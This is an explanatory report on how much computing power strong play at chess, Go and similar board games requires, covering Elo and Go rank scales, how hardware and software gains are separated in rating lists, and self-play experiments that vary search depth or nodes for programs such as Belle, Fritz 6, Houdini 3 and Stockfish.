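# How much computing power strong play at Go, chess and other board games needs, and whether the amount will keep falling

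## How playing strength and computing power are measured

In chess, Go, shogi (the Japanese relative of chess), checkers, Othello and Hex, two players move in turn, both see the whole position, and chance plays no part. Computers now beat the best human players at all of these games, and in chess and Go they first did it on large, expensive machines. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined 200 million chess positions a second, won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Off-the-shelf computers played that well not long after Deep Blue retired, and smartphones did a few years later, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. In *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025), a blogger who wanted a computer slow enough to give a top human an even game had to start from a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny board with roughly the processor of a fifteen-year-old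 budget phone. The chess program Stockfish 17.1 examines 2,200 positions a second on that board, about one ninety-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

Go followed the same pattern two decades later. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a professional on the full-sized board. Its larger version ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. Go programs of professional strength now run on a desktop computer.

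Faster chips explain part of this and better programs explain the rest, but it is hard to say how large each part is. The programs' share cannot be negligible, because in a 2014 experiment that Regan mentions, a chess program on a smartphone soundly beat a program ten years older running on hardware fifty times as fast. Measuring the shares, rather than relying on anecdotes like this one, requires a scale for strength, a way of counting computation, and a way to convert between the two.

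### How a program chooses a move

In principle, a program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides. For Go, Silver and colleagues give 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. That makes about 10^123 sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go, so every practical program examines only a tiny fraction of them. The methods differ in how they choose which sequences to examine.

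Chess programs have mostly used alpha-beta search. The program looks a certain number of plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. This formula counts a knight as a little over three pawns and a rook as about five, and adjusts for factors such as mobility and king safety. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta saves work by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. Suppose one move leads to a value of 3, and the first reply the program examines to an alternative holds that alternative to at most 2. The alternative is worse whatever the other replies are, so the program can skip them.

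How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. Regan explains that the best order cuts the number of positions to about its square root, so each extra ply of a chess search multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 30 to 40. Riskier shortcuts, such as searching unpromising moves to a smaller depth, bring the multiplier below 2. On the same chips, ten times the computation adds 1.3 plies at a multiplier of 6 and 3.3 plies at a multiplier of 2.

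For a long time nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go, and the first programs to reach strong amateur level did not use one. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a form of random sampling in which stored statistics guide each later sample (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021, *Monte Carlo Tree Search*). Each playout starts from the current position and follows the tree of moves built so far, favoring moves that have scored well or have been tried few times. It then adds a new position to the tree, finishes the game with quick, partly random moves, and records the result for every move on the path. After the last playout, the program typically plays the move with the most visits. Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program when AlphaGo appeared, ran 100,000 playouts a move.

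AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. A policy network gives each legal move a prior probability P. During a playout, the program picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1+N), where N is the number of earlier visits to that move. The program therefore tries moves with a high P first, and their bonus shrinks as N grows. A value network estimates who is winning in the new position. AlphaGo averaged that estimate with the result of a quick random game, and its successors dropped the random game. The networks can replace a great deal of search. Silver and colleagues report that one of their policy networks, with no lookahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 playouts.

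### The Elo scale

The usual scale for strength is the Elo rating, after the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. The formula also works backwards, and this is how testers rate programs. The larger version of AlphaGo won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which puts it about 210 points ahead.

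Estimating a rating gap from a match score is unreliable when the match is lopsided. Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. If all those games had been against one opponent, the formula would put the gap at about 1,080 points, and one more loss would have lowered it to about 960. Programs released many years apart often have gaps this large, so testers either compare them through a chain of intermediate opponents or give the weaker program an advantage.

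A chain of comparisons is reliable only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A outplays B and B outplays C, A should outplay C by the corresponding amount. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where Elo ratings carry no information. Even where strength is transitive, the predicted win rate depends on the choice of curve. In an example from Labelle (2016), *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, one player beats a second 80% of the time, and the second beats a third 80% of the time. The formula above predicts that the first beats the third in 94.1% of games, while a version based on the normal distribution, which Elo himself proposed, predicts 95.4%.

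Ratings are also relative to the pool of players they were calculated from. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. People and computers have played each other too rarely for ratings from their separate pools to be compared reliably; Regan counts only a few hundred games under standard tournament conditions in forty years. A program rated 3,500 on a list of programs is certainly far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, whose peak of 2,882 is the human record, but the difference between the two ratings is not a reliable measure of how much stronger.

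### Ranks and handicap stones in Go

Go had its own ranking system long before Elo. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, which is a free move at the start of the game, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the time. Professional ranks are much closer together, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart.

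Much of the evidence on Go programs is given in ranks and stones, and converting these to Elo is unreliable. The European Go Federation (EGF) sets grades 100 points apart on its own scale, which differs from Elo, with 1 dan at 2100 and a new professional at 2700, level with an amateur 7 dan. In its formula, the odds of winning depend on 7·ln(3300 − r), where r is the rating, so 100 points make a bigger difference near the top. One grade equals 39 Elo at 20 kyu and 187 at 6 dan. This fits players' experience that stronger players are more consistent and more often turn a small advantage into a win. Other estimates of a grade's Elo value, several of them collected by Labelle, vary widely.

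| Basis of the estimate | Level | Elo per stone or rank |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of the EGF | 20 kyu | 39 |
| Formula of the EGF | 1 dan | 106 |
| Formula of the EGF | 6 dan | 187 |
| Rules of the IGS server, in Labelle | all | about 50 |
| Rules of the KGS server, in Labelle | 30 to 5 kyu | 148 |
| Rules of the KGS server, in Labelle | 2 dan and above | 226 |
| Silver and colleagues, for KGS | amateur dan | 230 |
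| American Go Association, in Labelle | all | about 270 |
| Professional results under different komi, in Labelle | professional | about 302 |

Komi is the number of points White receives for moving second. The last estimate assumes that a stone is worth 14 points and extrapolates boldly from the value of one stone. Labelle regards any constant value as wrong and the American figure as clearly too high for weak players, which seems right. A program that climbed from beginner to professional passed through the whole range of strength, so the total depends on which column of numbers one uses.

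### Counting computation

Playing compute is the computation a program uses to choose its moves. Its natural unit is the node, which is one position examined in the search. Nodes per move equal nodes per second times seconds per move, so a phone that runs at a tenth of a desktop's speed can do the same search in ten times the time. Any statement about how little hardware a level of play requires is therefore incomplete without the time allowed.

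Node counts are a good measure within one program but a poor one between programs, because the amount of computation per node varies. AlphaGo's policy network took 3 milliseconds to select a move, while the simpler rule it used inside random games took 2 microseconds, or 1/1,500 as long. A program that examines far fewer nodes than its rival may therefore be doing more arithmetic. The number of processors is also an imperfect measure, because chess programs get less than the full benefit of each extra core. A machine with a hundred processors does not search as well as a single processor a hundred times as fast.

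Programs with neural networks also need computing power for training, which developers do once, before the program plays. A count of nodes per move doesn't include this training compute. Training and playing compute can substitute for each other. In his experiments with Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computation in play. A fall in playing compute may therefore reflect a better method, or just a larger training run done by someone else.

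Price and energy are separate measures from the amount of computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that a fall in dollar cost combines the effects of better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. They report that the arithmetic needed to reach one fixed standard of image recognition fell tenfold, while the dollar cost fell 184-fold. Energy matters most for a phone, where battery and heat limit how long the chip can run at full speed. A chip that does twice the work per joule halves the energy used for each move without changing the number of nodes searched.

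### From rating points to computing power

On a graph of rating against playing compute, where each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in compute, an old program and a new one each trace a rising line, with the new program's line above the old one's. The vertical gap between the lines is the gain in strength at fixed compute, which rating lists try to measure by running all programs on equal hardware. The horizontal gap is the reduction in compute at fixed strength, which matters more to someone who wants to run a program on a phone. Hernandez and Brown generally prefer the horizontal measure, because a tenfold change in compute means the same thing in every field, unlike a one-point change in performance.

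If the lines are straight, one gap gives the other. Let the old program's rating be

R = a + g·log10(C),

where C is its playing compute and g the number of Elo points that a tenfold increase adds. A new program is E points stronger at the same C. To catch up, the old one needs a larger amount C′ such that g·log10(C′/C) = E, and so

C′/C = 10^(E/g).

This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates g at 242 for chess, so each doubling of computation adds about 73 Elo. A software advance of 600 Elo is then worth 10^(600/242), or about 300 times as much computation, which is a little over eight doublings.

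Small differences in g, the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in computation, greatly change the estimate of computation needed. A 600-point gain corresponds to 1,000 times the computation if g is 200, but only 100 times if g is 300. In Go, the number of Elo points in a one-stone grade is also uncertain. A new professional is six grades above 1 dan, a gap of about 840 Elo by the European formula or 1,380 at 230 points a grade. Thompson and colleagues put g at 246 for Go, so the gap corresponds to about 2,700 times the computation by the first estimate and 400,000 times by the second.

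The lines are also not quite straight. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reviewed Go experiments in which each doubling of computation added fewer points than the one before, so g varies with strength. The exponent should then be a sum over the parts of the range, with the points in each part divided by that part's g. If g is 300 over the first 300 points and 150 over the next 300, the exponent is 1 + 2 = 3, and the factor is 1,000. Using the average g of 225 in the simple formula would give about 460.

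The factor also depends on which program one moves along its line. One can give the old program more computation until it matches the new one, which uses the old program's g, often at amounts of computation its programmers never had in mind. Or one can give the new program less computation until it equals the old one, which uses the new program's g and is the better guide to what a small device can do. The two methods give the same factor only if the lines are parallel.

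Grace uses the same arithmetic to divide past progress between hardware and software, subtracting the gain expected from faster hardware from the total rise in rating and crediting the rest to software. In a hypothetical case, the best programs gain 500 points while computers become 30 times faster. At g = 242, hardware accounts for about 357 points and software for 143. At g = 150, software becomes the larger contributor, with 278 points to hardware's 222.

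A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough to reach a given strength but nobody has written the program. Hippke introduced the idea to computer chess in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he put Stockfish 8 at about 3,000 Elo when limited to the computation of a 300 MHz Pentium II, an ordinary home processor of 1997. Kasparov's peak was 2,851. If that estimate is sound, a desktop computer could have won the 1997 match with software that was not written until years later. This kind of overhang can be measured only once the better program exists. AI forecasters also use the term in another sense. In *Hardware overhang*, AI Impacts uses it to mean that enough hardware exists to run many copies of a powerful system as soon as the first one works.

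## What rating lists and match records show

Grace gathered several decades of results, up to 2013, from chess programs playing one another and Go programs playing people. The best chess programs had gained around 50 Elo a year over four decades, and the best Go programs about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Grace attributed roughly half of the progress in each game to hardware. The yearly rates come fairly directly from the records, but the split is a much rougher estimate, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats it only "with low confidence".

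### Chess ratings up to 2013

Grace's longest continuous chess record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). The association tests programs at a slow tournament pace, which *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) gives as 40 moves in two hours and then 20 moves an hour. All programs run on a standard computer, which the association periodically replaces with a faster one. The top year-end rating rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 Elo a year. For earlier decades Grace had to use other people's estimates. One, which L. Stephen Coles made in 1994, comes to about 40 Elo a year since 1960.

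SSDF upgrades its computers, so its trend reflects both better programs and faster machines. Two newer lists, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), try to keep hardware constant. CCRL's testers use their own machines, which differ in speed, so CCRL adjusts the thinking time. Under its early rules, a tester timed the chess program Crafty on a fixed set of calculations. The reference computer, which had a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor, took 48 seconds, and each program playing on it got 40 minutes for every 40 moves. On a machine that took 55 seconds, each program got 46 minutes, so that it should examine about the same number of positions per move as on the reference computer. Adjusting by clock speed would not have achieved this, because processors differ in how much they do per cycle. One forum member measured 68 seconds on a 3.0 GHz Pentium 4 and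 only 50 seconds on a 2.0 GHz Pentium M.

Grace subtracts the expected effect of faster hardware from the total gain, so the result is no more reliable than the estimate of that effect. According to forum folklore, each doubling of processor speed adds 60 points. At that rate, hardware supplies 30 of the 50 points gained each year if speed doubles every two years, or 40 if it doubles every 18 months.

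David Levy and Monroe Newborn had gone further and credited hardware with nearly all of the improvement. They observed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 points for each extra ply that faster machines allowed them to search, and took this as the value of a ply. Grace objects that this assumes no software progress. The chess program Rybka improved by about 200 points on equal hardware between version 1.1, the best of 2006, and version 4.1. It would be surprising if programmers had achieved nothing comparable in the 1980s. This is a good objection, but it doesn't establish how many points software added in those years.

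### The jump of 2008

The top rating on the SSDF list rose abruptly at the end of 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures the jump at about four years of normal progress, in a record that is otherwise close to a straight line from 1984 to 2018. SSDF had switched from a 1.2 GHz Athlon to an Intel Q6600 with four cores, twice the clock speed and a 64-bit operating system. In the same edition, Deep Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top. From the list alone, the whole jump could be attributed to either the new hardware or the new program.

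The other lists did not change hardware at that time, so they can be used to separate the software gain from the hardware gain. In rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, which tabulates the best program of each year, Rybka 3 is 87 points above the 2007 leader on CCRL and 107 points above it on CEGT, with one processor each. For the hardware gain, Grace notes that the average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points. Together, the two gains come to a little over 200 points, or about four years' progress at 50 points a year.

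SSDF also tested some programs on both computers, and ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reports the results. Deep Fritz 11 on the new machine was rated 166 points higher than Fritz 11 on the old one, so an upgrade can raise one program's rating much more than the average. Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,066 on the old Athlon, only 19 points below Deep Fritz 11 with four cores at twice the clock speed.

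Grace tried to divide the average gain of 120 points among the hardware changes. Comparisons on CCRL suggested about 30 points for the 64-bit system and 30 to 60 for each of the two doublings of the number of processors. That leaves between 0 and 30 points for the doubling of clock speed. Grace calls these numbers close to the folklore figure of 60 points per doubling, but 30 is only half of that. If processor speed doubled every two years and each doubling added 30 points, faster processors would supply only 15 of the 50 points gained each year.

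The lists also misled Grace by appearing to show no progress in the five years between Rybka 3 and 2013. In rebel13.nl's later table, the best program gained 118 points on CCRL over that period and 169 on CEGT. The difference is probably because Grace took the top rating from successive archived editions of each list, and list operators sometimes recalibrate their ratings. At the start of 2012, all the leading programs on CEGT lost around 200 points at once, although none had become weaker. A recalibration of that size can hide several years of progress. The rebel13.nl table seems to avoid this problem by taking all its ratings from a single edition of each list.

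### Go records before the professionals lost

Go has no equally long list of programs on known hardware, so Grace pieced the history together from games against people. At the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000, the winning program went on to play *insei*, young trainees of about 6 dan, with larger prizes for smaller handicaps. Programs improved unevenly, by slightly less than a stone a year on average. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others. In late 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, received 11 stones from each of three *insei* and beat two of them. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts this to a rank of about 6 kyu.

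From the mid-2000s, Go programs played on KGS, an online server where they earned ranks against many human opponents. Zen19 gained close to one dan a year there from 2009 to 2013. The evidence for the 1980s is mostly the recollections of people in the field. One of them, David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that the early data are poor.

Hardware is the weakest part of this evidence. Grace could not find out what hardware the Ing challengers used. On KGS, a program's owner could connect any computer, and owners tended to use better ones for important tournaments. Grace therefore estimated the effect of hardware from experiments, in which doubling the computation added roughly 100 Elo in the middle of the range. With a doubling every two years, that is about 50 Elo a year. Hardware then supplied about half of the yearly gain of one stone if a stone is worth 106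 Elo, as the European formula implies at 1 dan, but less than a quarter if a stone is worth 230 Elo, the figure that Silver and colleagues used for KGS.

A deeper difficulty is that the effect of hardware changed over time. According to computer-go.info, extra processing power did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Chess programs could use it to search deeper, but Go programs had no good way to use it. This changed in 2006 with UCT, the version of Monte Carlo tree search that made the method succeed in Go, because a UCT search makes good use of extra playouts and can run on many processors at once. Doubling a program's speed, which had added almost nothing before, now added 100 Elo. If we subtract, those points count as a hardware gain, even though the faster hardware would not have produced them without the new algorithm. Because the gain depended on hardware and software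 together, there is no unique way to divide it between them.

### Estimating the effect of hardware from the record

Thompson and colleagues estimated the effect of hardware from the historical record. They looked up how much computing power past programs had used and fitted a straight line through the programs' ratings. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019, and their Go data start in 1990. They measured computing power in positions per second for chess and in arithmetic operations per second for Go.

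| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Elo per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Standard error of that slope | 16 | 24 |
| Share of the variation in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line, in Elo | 180 | 396 |
| Average gain in Elo per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | 95% |

The Go figures agree fairly well with Grace's. Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's rank from its opponents and handicaps, then converted ranks to points with the European federation's scale. If they used that scale's 100-point grades, 84 points a year is a little under one grade, and tenfold computing power adds about two and a half grades.

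One study concluded that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess performance and that everything else, including better algorithms, explains only 12%. The study's own figures seem to support this. Computing power grew 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo, so this growth accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 Elo gained each year, leaving less than 4 for software. The same calculation for Go attributes 71 of the 84 Elo gained each year to computing power.

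The calculation assumes, however, that the slope of 242 measures the effect of computing power alone. Software was improving over the same years. Suppose that a program's rating is

R = a + h·log10(C) + s·t,

where C is computing power, h the true effect of a tenfold increase, t the year, and s the number of Elo points that software adds each year. If log10(C) itself rises by a steady amount c every year, a line fitted to ratings and computing power alone will have the slope

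g = h + s/c.

In chess c is 0.14, so software progress of 17 Elo a year would add about 120 to the slope. The fitted slope of 242 could therefore reflect a true effect of 242 per tenfold increase in computing power with no software progress, or a true effect of about 120 with software contributing as much as hardware. The points would lie equally close to the line in both cases, so the 88% can't be used to tell which is right. It measures how closely ratings follow computing power, and when two causes grow together, each will appear to explain nearly all of the change in ratings.

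Thompson and colleagues know that two rising trends can correlate without one causing the other, so they rely mainly on other evidence. Engineers in each field have run experiments showing that more computation improves results, and the designers of Deep Blue planned their machine on the assumption that ten times the speed was worth 200 rating points. Thompson and colleagues also argue that owners would not have kept paying for more expensive systems if the extra power had not helped. They accept that the case is weaker for chess after 1997, when the cost of the computers began to fall.

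This settles the direction of causation, which was hardly in doubt for board games, but not the size of the effect, because the 242 still comes from the fitted line. Near the end of the paper, Thompson and colleagues describe their result more cautiously, as the contribution of computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to use it. By that description, much of what Grace counted as software could count as part of computing power's contribution.

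Thompson and colleagues also ran a statistical test that partly removes a shared trend by relating changes in rating to changes in computing power, instead of relating the levels. In Go the slope falls only from 246 to 209. In chess it falls from 242 to 93, with a margin of error that runs from slightly below zero to about 200, and changes in computing power explain only 3% of the variation. They point out that the test is demanding, since programmers may need years to make full use of a faster machine. Errors in the old figures for positions per second would also pull the slope down. So 93 isn't a reliable estimate of the true effect in chess, but the test gives little support to 242.

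The lists with constant hardware are better evidence. Between 2006 and 2021 the best single-processor program gained 585 points on CCRL and 778 on CEGT, according to rebel13.nl's table. That is 39 or 52 points a year with no increase in computation, compared with the less than 4 points a year that the regression attributes to software. Some of the difference may come from the scale, since these ratings are based entirely on games between programs, and the years 2006 to 2021 cover only the end of the regression's series. The regression may be more accurate for the early decades, because experiments with the program Belle in the 1970s, which Grace describes, found a slope about as steep among weak programs. For chess since 2006, the regression greatly understates how much software has contributed.

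In Go the effects of hardware and software are even harder to separate, because the largest advance in software came with the largest computers. Computer-go.info, a main source for the regression, lists an event in November 2014 that was played on two-core laptops. Eleven months later AlphaGo played on a cluster of more than a thousand processors, using a kind of neural network that programmers had only just begun to try. The SSDF list had the same problem in 2008, on a much smaller scale.

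### Ratings since 2013

Chess programs have kept improving on the same hardware. Computer Chess Index (2026) has tested successive versions of Stockfish on one ordinary desktop processor, at three speeds of play.

| Time per side for a game, before small additions per move | Stockfish 8 (November 2016) | Stockfish 14.1 (October 2021) | Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | Elo per year, 2016–2021 | Elo per year, 2021–2026 |
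|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 3,032 | 3,448 | 3,553 | 83 | 25 |
| 60 seconds | 3,279 | 3,579 | 3,627 | 60 | 11 |
| 144 seconds | 3,309 | 3,606 | 3,665 | 60 | 14 |

The largest step came in September 2020 with Stockfish 12, which introduced a small neural network (NNUE) that evaluates positions quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish 12 was rated 168 points higher than Stockfish 11 in the fastest games and 90 points higher in the slowest. Since 2021, progress has been much slower at all three speeds.

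Part of the slowdown probably comes from how ratings are measured. Two very strong programs that start from a balanced position draw most of their games, and each draw pulls their ratings together even if one program is clearly better. A post in the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* describes two remedies: leaving draws out of the calculation, or starting games from positions in which one side is already close to winning. Pohl (2026) uses the second. In 39,000 games from such openings, White won 14,231 and Black won 41. The better program wins more often with White and holds more draws with Black.

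On Pohl's list, Stockfish 18 is 64 points ahead of Stockfish 16, compared with 20 and 44 points in the two slower columns of Computer Chess Index. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, adds another 30, for a total gain of 94 points in a little over three years, on one thread of the same type of notebook processor, with 30 minutes a side. An experimental version from November 2026 was a further 15 points ahead, so software progress at the top has not stopped. But a point on this scale is not the same as a point from balanced openings, so dividing these 94 points by Thompson and colleagues' slope would give a meaningless number. Pohl calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to discourage comparison with human ratings.

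Small differences at the top of the large public lists deserve little weight. Barua (2024), in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, complained that CCRL rated Stockfish 17 below Stockfish 16.1, and both below the version of June 2023. In Pohl's tests, each of these releases was stronger than the one before. CCRL also keeps a list for Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. In *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), Stockfish 18 led that list with 4,103 points. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (2026), it had 4,093 points and ranked behind a program named Reckless, which had 4,101. Each rating has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the two were level.

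SSDF still changes its hardware, and programs rated on both old and new machines give a more recent estimate of how much an upgrade raises ratings. After the Q6600, it moved to a computer with an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X at 3.6 GHz. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rates the program Arasan 23.4 at 3,439 on the old machine and 3,524 on the new one, a gain of 85 points. The new machine has twice the cores and one and a half times the clock speed, so it has at least three times the raw computing power. A slope of 242 would predict a gain of 115 points or more. Arasan had played only 160 games on the new machine, so its rating there could be wrong by some tens of points. Lc0 led the list and was the first program on it to pass 3,600.

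In Go, matches against people stopped being a useful record once no professional could win them, and the graph on computer-go.info stops in 2017. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the strongest program is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, rated 5,135, and the best human is Shin Jinseo, rated 3,800. Most of that gap comes from games between programs, so it has the same weakness as a comparison of Stockfish with Carlsen. Current Go programs play each other on a public server called CGOS, and shogi programs on one called Floodgate. Programs on both servers run on their owners' machines, as they do on KGS, so a rise in the top rating could come from a better program or a more powerful computer.

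### What constant hardware can and cannot show

A rating list that keeps hardware constant shows whether a new program would beat an old one on the same computer, which a match record can't show. Apart from measurement error, any gain by the newer program on such a list comes from software. Match records show how strong the best available combination of program and computer was in a given year. They also relate that strength to human ratings, to which lists of programs are now only loosely tied.

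Holding hardware constant still requires choosing the hardware, and the choice affects the result. CCRL used to set its clock by an Athlon, on which a program got 40 minutes for 40 moves, with Crafty as the benchmark. It now uses an Intel i7-4770K, with 15 minutes for 40 moves and Stockfish 10 as the benchmark. The shorter time roughly cancels the faster chip, so the amount of computation should be similar. But Lc0 performs best on a graphics chip, and neither reference setup includes one. In the thread *CCRL Chess Engine Match Standards* (2019), a critic argued that a list tied to a processor from 2005 could not show Lc0 to be the strongest program on modern machines. Another member replied that ratings are relative to the pool anyway, which is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a different reference machine could change the order within the pool. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating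 List*, Schröder (2026) agreed with another forum member that no fair hardware configuration existed for such tests.

Programmers also write for the chips available at the time. The Stockfish team describes adapting version 18 to modern processor instructions. This counts as software progress because the program does more with the same recent chip, but the gain disappears on chips without those instructions. A rating list based on games run on a recent processor therefore somewhat overstates how much a new program would improve play on an old computer.

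Measured progress also depends on how ratings are calculated. CCRL and CEGT test many of the same programs at broadly similar speeds, yet from 2006 to 2021 the top rating rose by 585 points on CCRL and 778 on CEGT. According to rebel13.nl, the difference comes from their rating software, BayesElo for CCRL and Ordo for CEGT. The site also cites a suggestion by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman that BayesElo gives draws double weight. Nearly half of the difference arose in 2020, when chess programs began using NNUE and the best program gained 125 points on CEGT and 38 on CCRL. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase in computation, the total gain is equivalent to about 260 times the computation on CCRL and about 1,600 times on CEGT. If the true gain per tenfold increase is lower, as the evidence since 2006 suggests, both factors are larger.

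## Experiments that give one program more or less computing power

Computers and programs improved together in the rating records, so the effect of computing power alone has to be inferred. Experiments can measure it directly by taking one version of a program, changing only the amount of computation it may use, and playing it against itself or a fixed opponent. Repeatedly doubling the computation produces a series of ratings. These experiments are the best evidence of how many Elo points extra computation adds.

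Experimenters have varied search depth, the number of nodes or playouts, thinking time, and the number of processors. Results given per ply need converting to results per doubling of computation before they show the effect of faster hardware. A gain of 200 points a ply is 77 points a doubling if each extra ply takes six times the computation, or 2.6 doublings, but 200 points a doubling if it takes only twice the computation.

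### Belle and the dispute over flattening

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, began this kind of experiment in the 1970s with Belle, a chess machine that became computer world champion. He had Belle play against versions of itself that differed only in how many plies they searched. According to Grace, each extra ply added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above 2,000, which Belle reached at about seven plies. If each extra ply multiplies the computation by six, 200 points per ply is equivalent to 257 points per tenfold increase in computation, close to the 242 that Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso estimated from historical ratings.

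It was unclear whether the slowdown above 2,000 was real, because each pairing of Belle versions played only 20 games. A score of 15 out of 20 implies a lead of 191 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 points to nearly 480. Other teams repeated the experiment with their own programs, mostly in matches of 16 to 80 games, and found average gains of 195 to 232 points a ply. Some saw a hint of smaller gains from six plies onward, but in a program called The Turk, the deeper version's winning margin grew with depth. Heinz reviewed these experiments in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000) and concluded that none had enough games to measure the gains reliably. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000.

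Indirect evidence suggested that deep searches were still useful. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monroe Newborn had Crafty search 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies. From the ninth ply on, each further ply changed the program's preferred move in 15 to 17% of positions, and this rate hardly declined with depth. But a changed move is not necessarily a much better one, so the experiment did not show how many rating points the extra plies added.

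Heinz then ran an experiment large enough to detect a slowdown. Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, played 14,650 games against itself in seven matches. In each match, one version searched one ply deeper than the other.

| Depths compared, in plies | Games | Wins for the deeper version | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
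| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The last plies added less than the first, with 95% confidence, but there were too few data to determine how quickly the gain was falling.

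In the discussion below *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a commenter calls the early reports that Belle's gains flattened suspicious, because so little computation went into them, and suggests that chess programmers mistake a logarithmic law or a power law for a curve that levels off. The objection is fair for Belle, since 20-game matches cannot establish a slowdown. But under a logarithmic law every doubling of computing power would bring an equal gain, and neither Fritz nor the programs tested since have shown this.

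### Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8

Later experimenters had faster computers and could test a much wider range. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos used Houdini 3, the top-rated chess program of 2013. The program played twelve matches against itself, with one side searching twice as many nodes per move as the other, from 4,000 against 2,000 in the first match to 8.2 million against 4.1 million in the last. The fastest matches had 5,000 games and the slowest had 1,000. The first doubling added 303 points and the twelfth added 78.

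Hippke rated Stockfish 8 with less and less computing power. CCRL had rated the program at 3,302 when it had 15 minutes for 40 moves on an Athlon processor, which Hippke calculated to be 17.5 million nodes a move. Stockfish then played itself with one side given half the time, and Hippke subtracted the difference in strength from 3,302 to rate the slower version. Twelve halvings reduced the search to 4,300 nodes a move. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335.

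The two ladders cover nearly the same range. Each row in this table has sixteen times as many nodes as the row above, or four doublings.

| Nodes per move | Stockfish 8 rating | Stockfish 8 gain | Houdini 3 gain over about the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | | |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 899 | 904 |
| 1.09 million | 3,205 | 403 | 541 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 97 | 250 (three doublings only) |

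The results in the first range agree closely, even though two different people tested two different programs. In the last range, a doubling added an average of 24 points to Stockfish 8 and 83 to Houdini 3. Thompson, Ge and Manso's estimate of 73 points a doubling is about right for Houdini at several million nodes a move, but it is three times Stockfish 8's gain there and about a third of either program's gain at 10,000 nodes.

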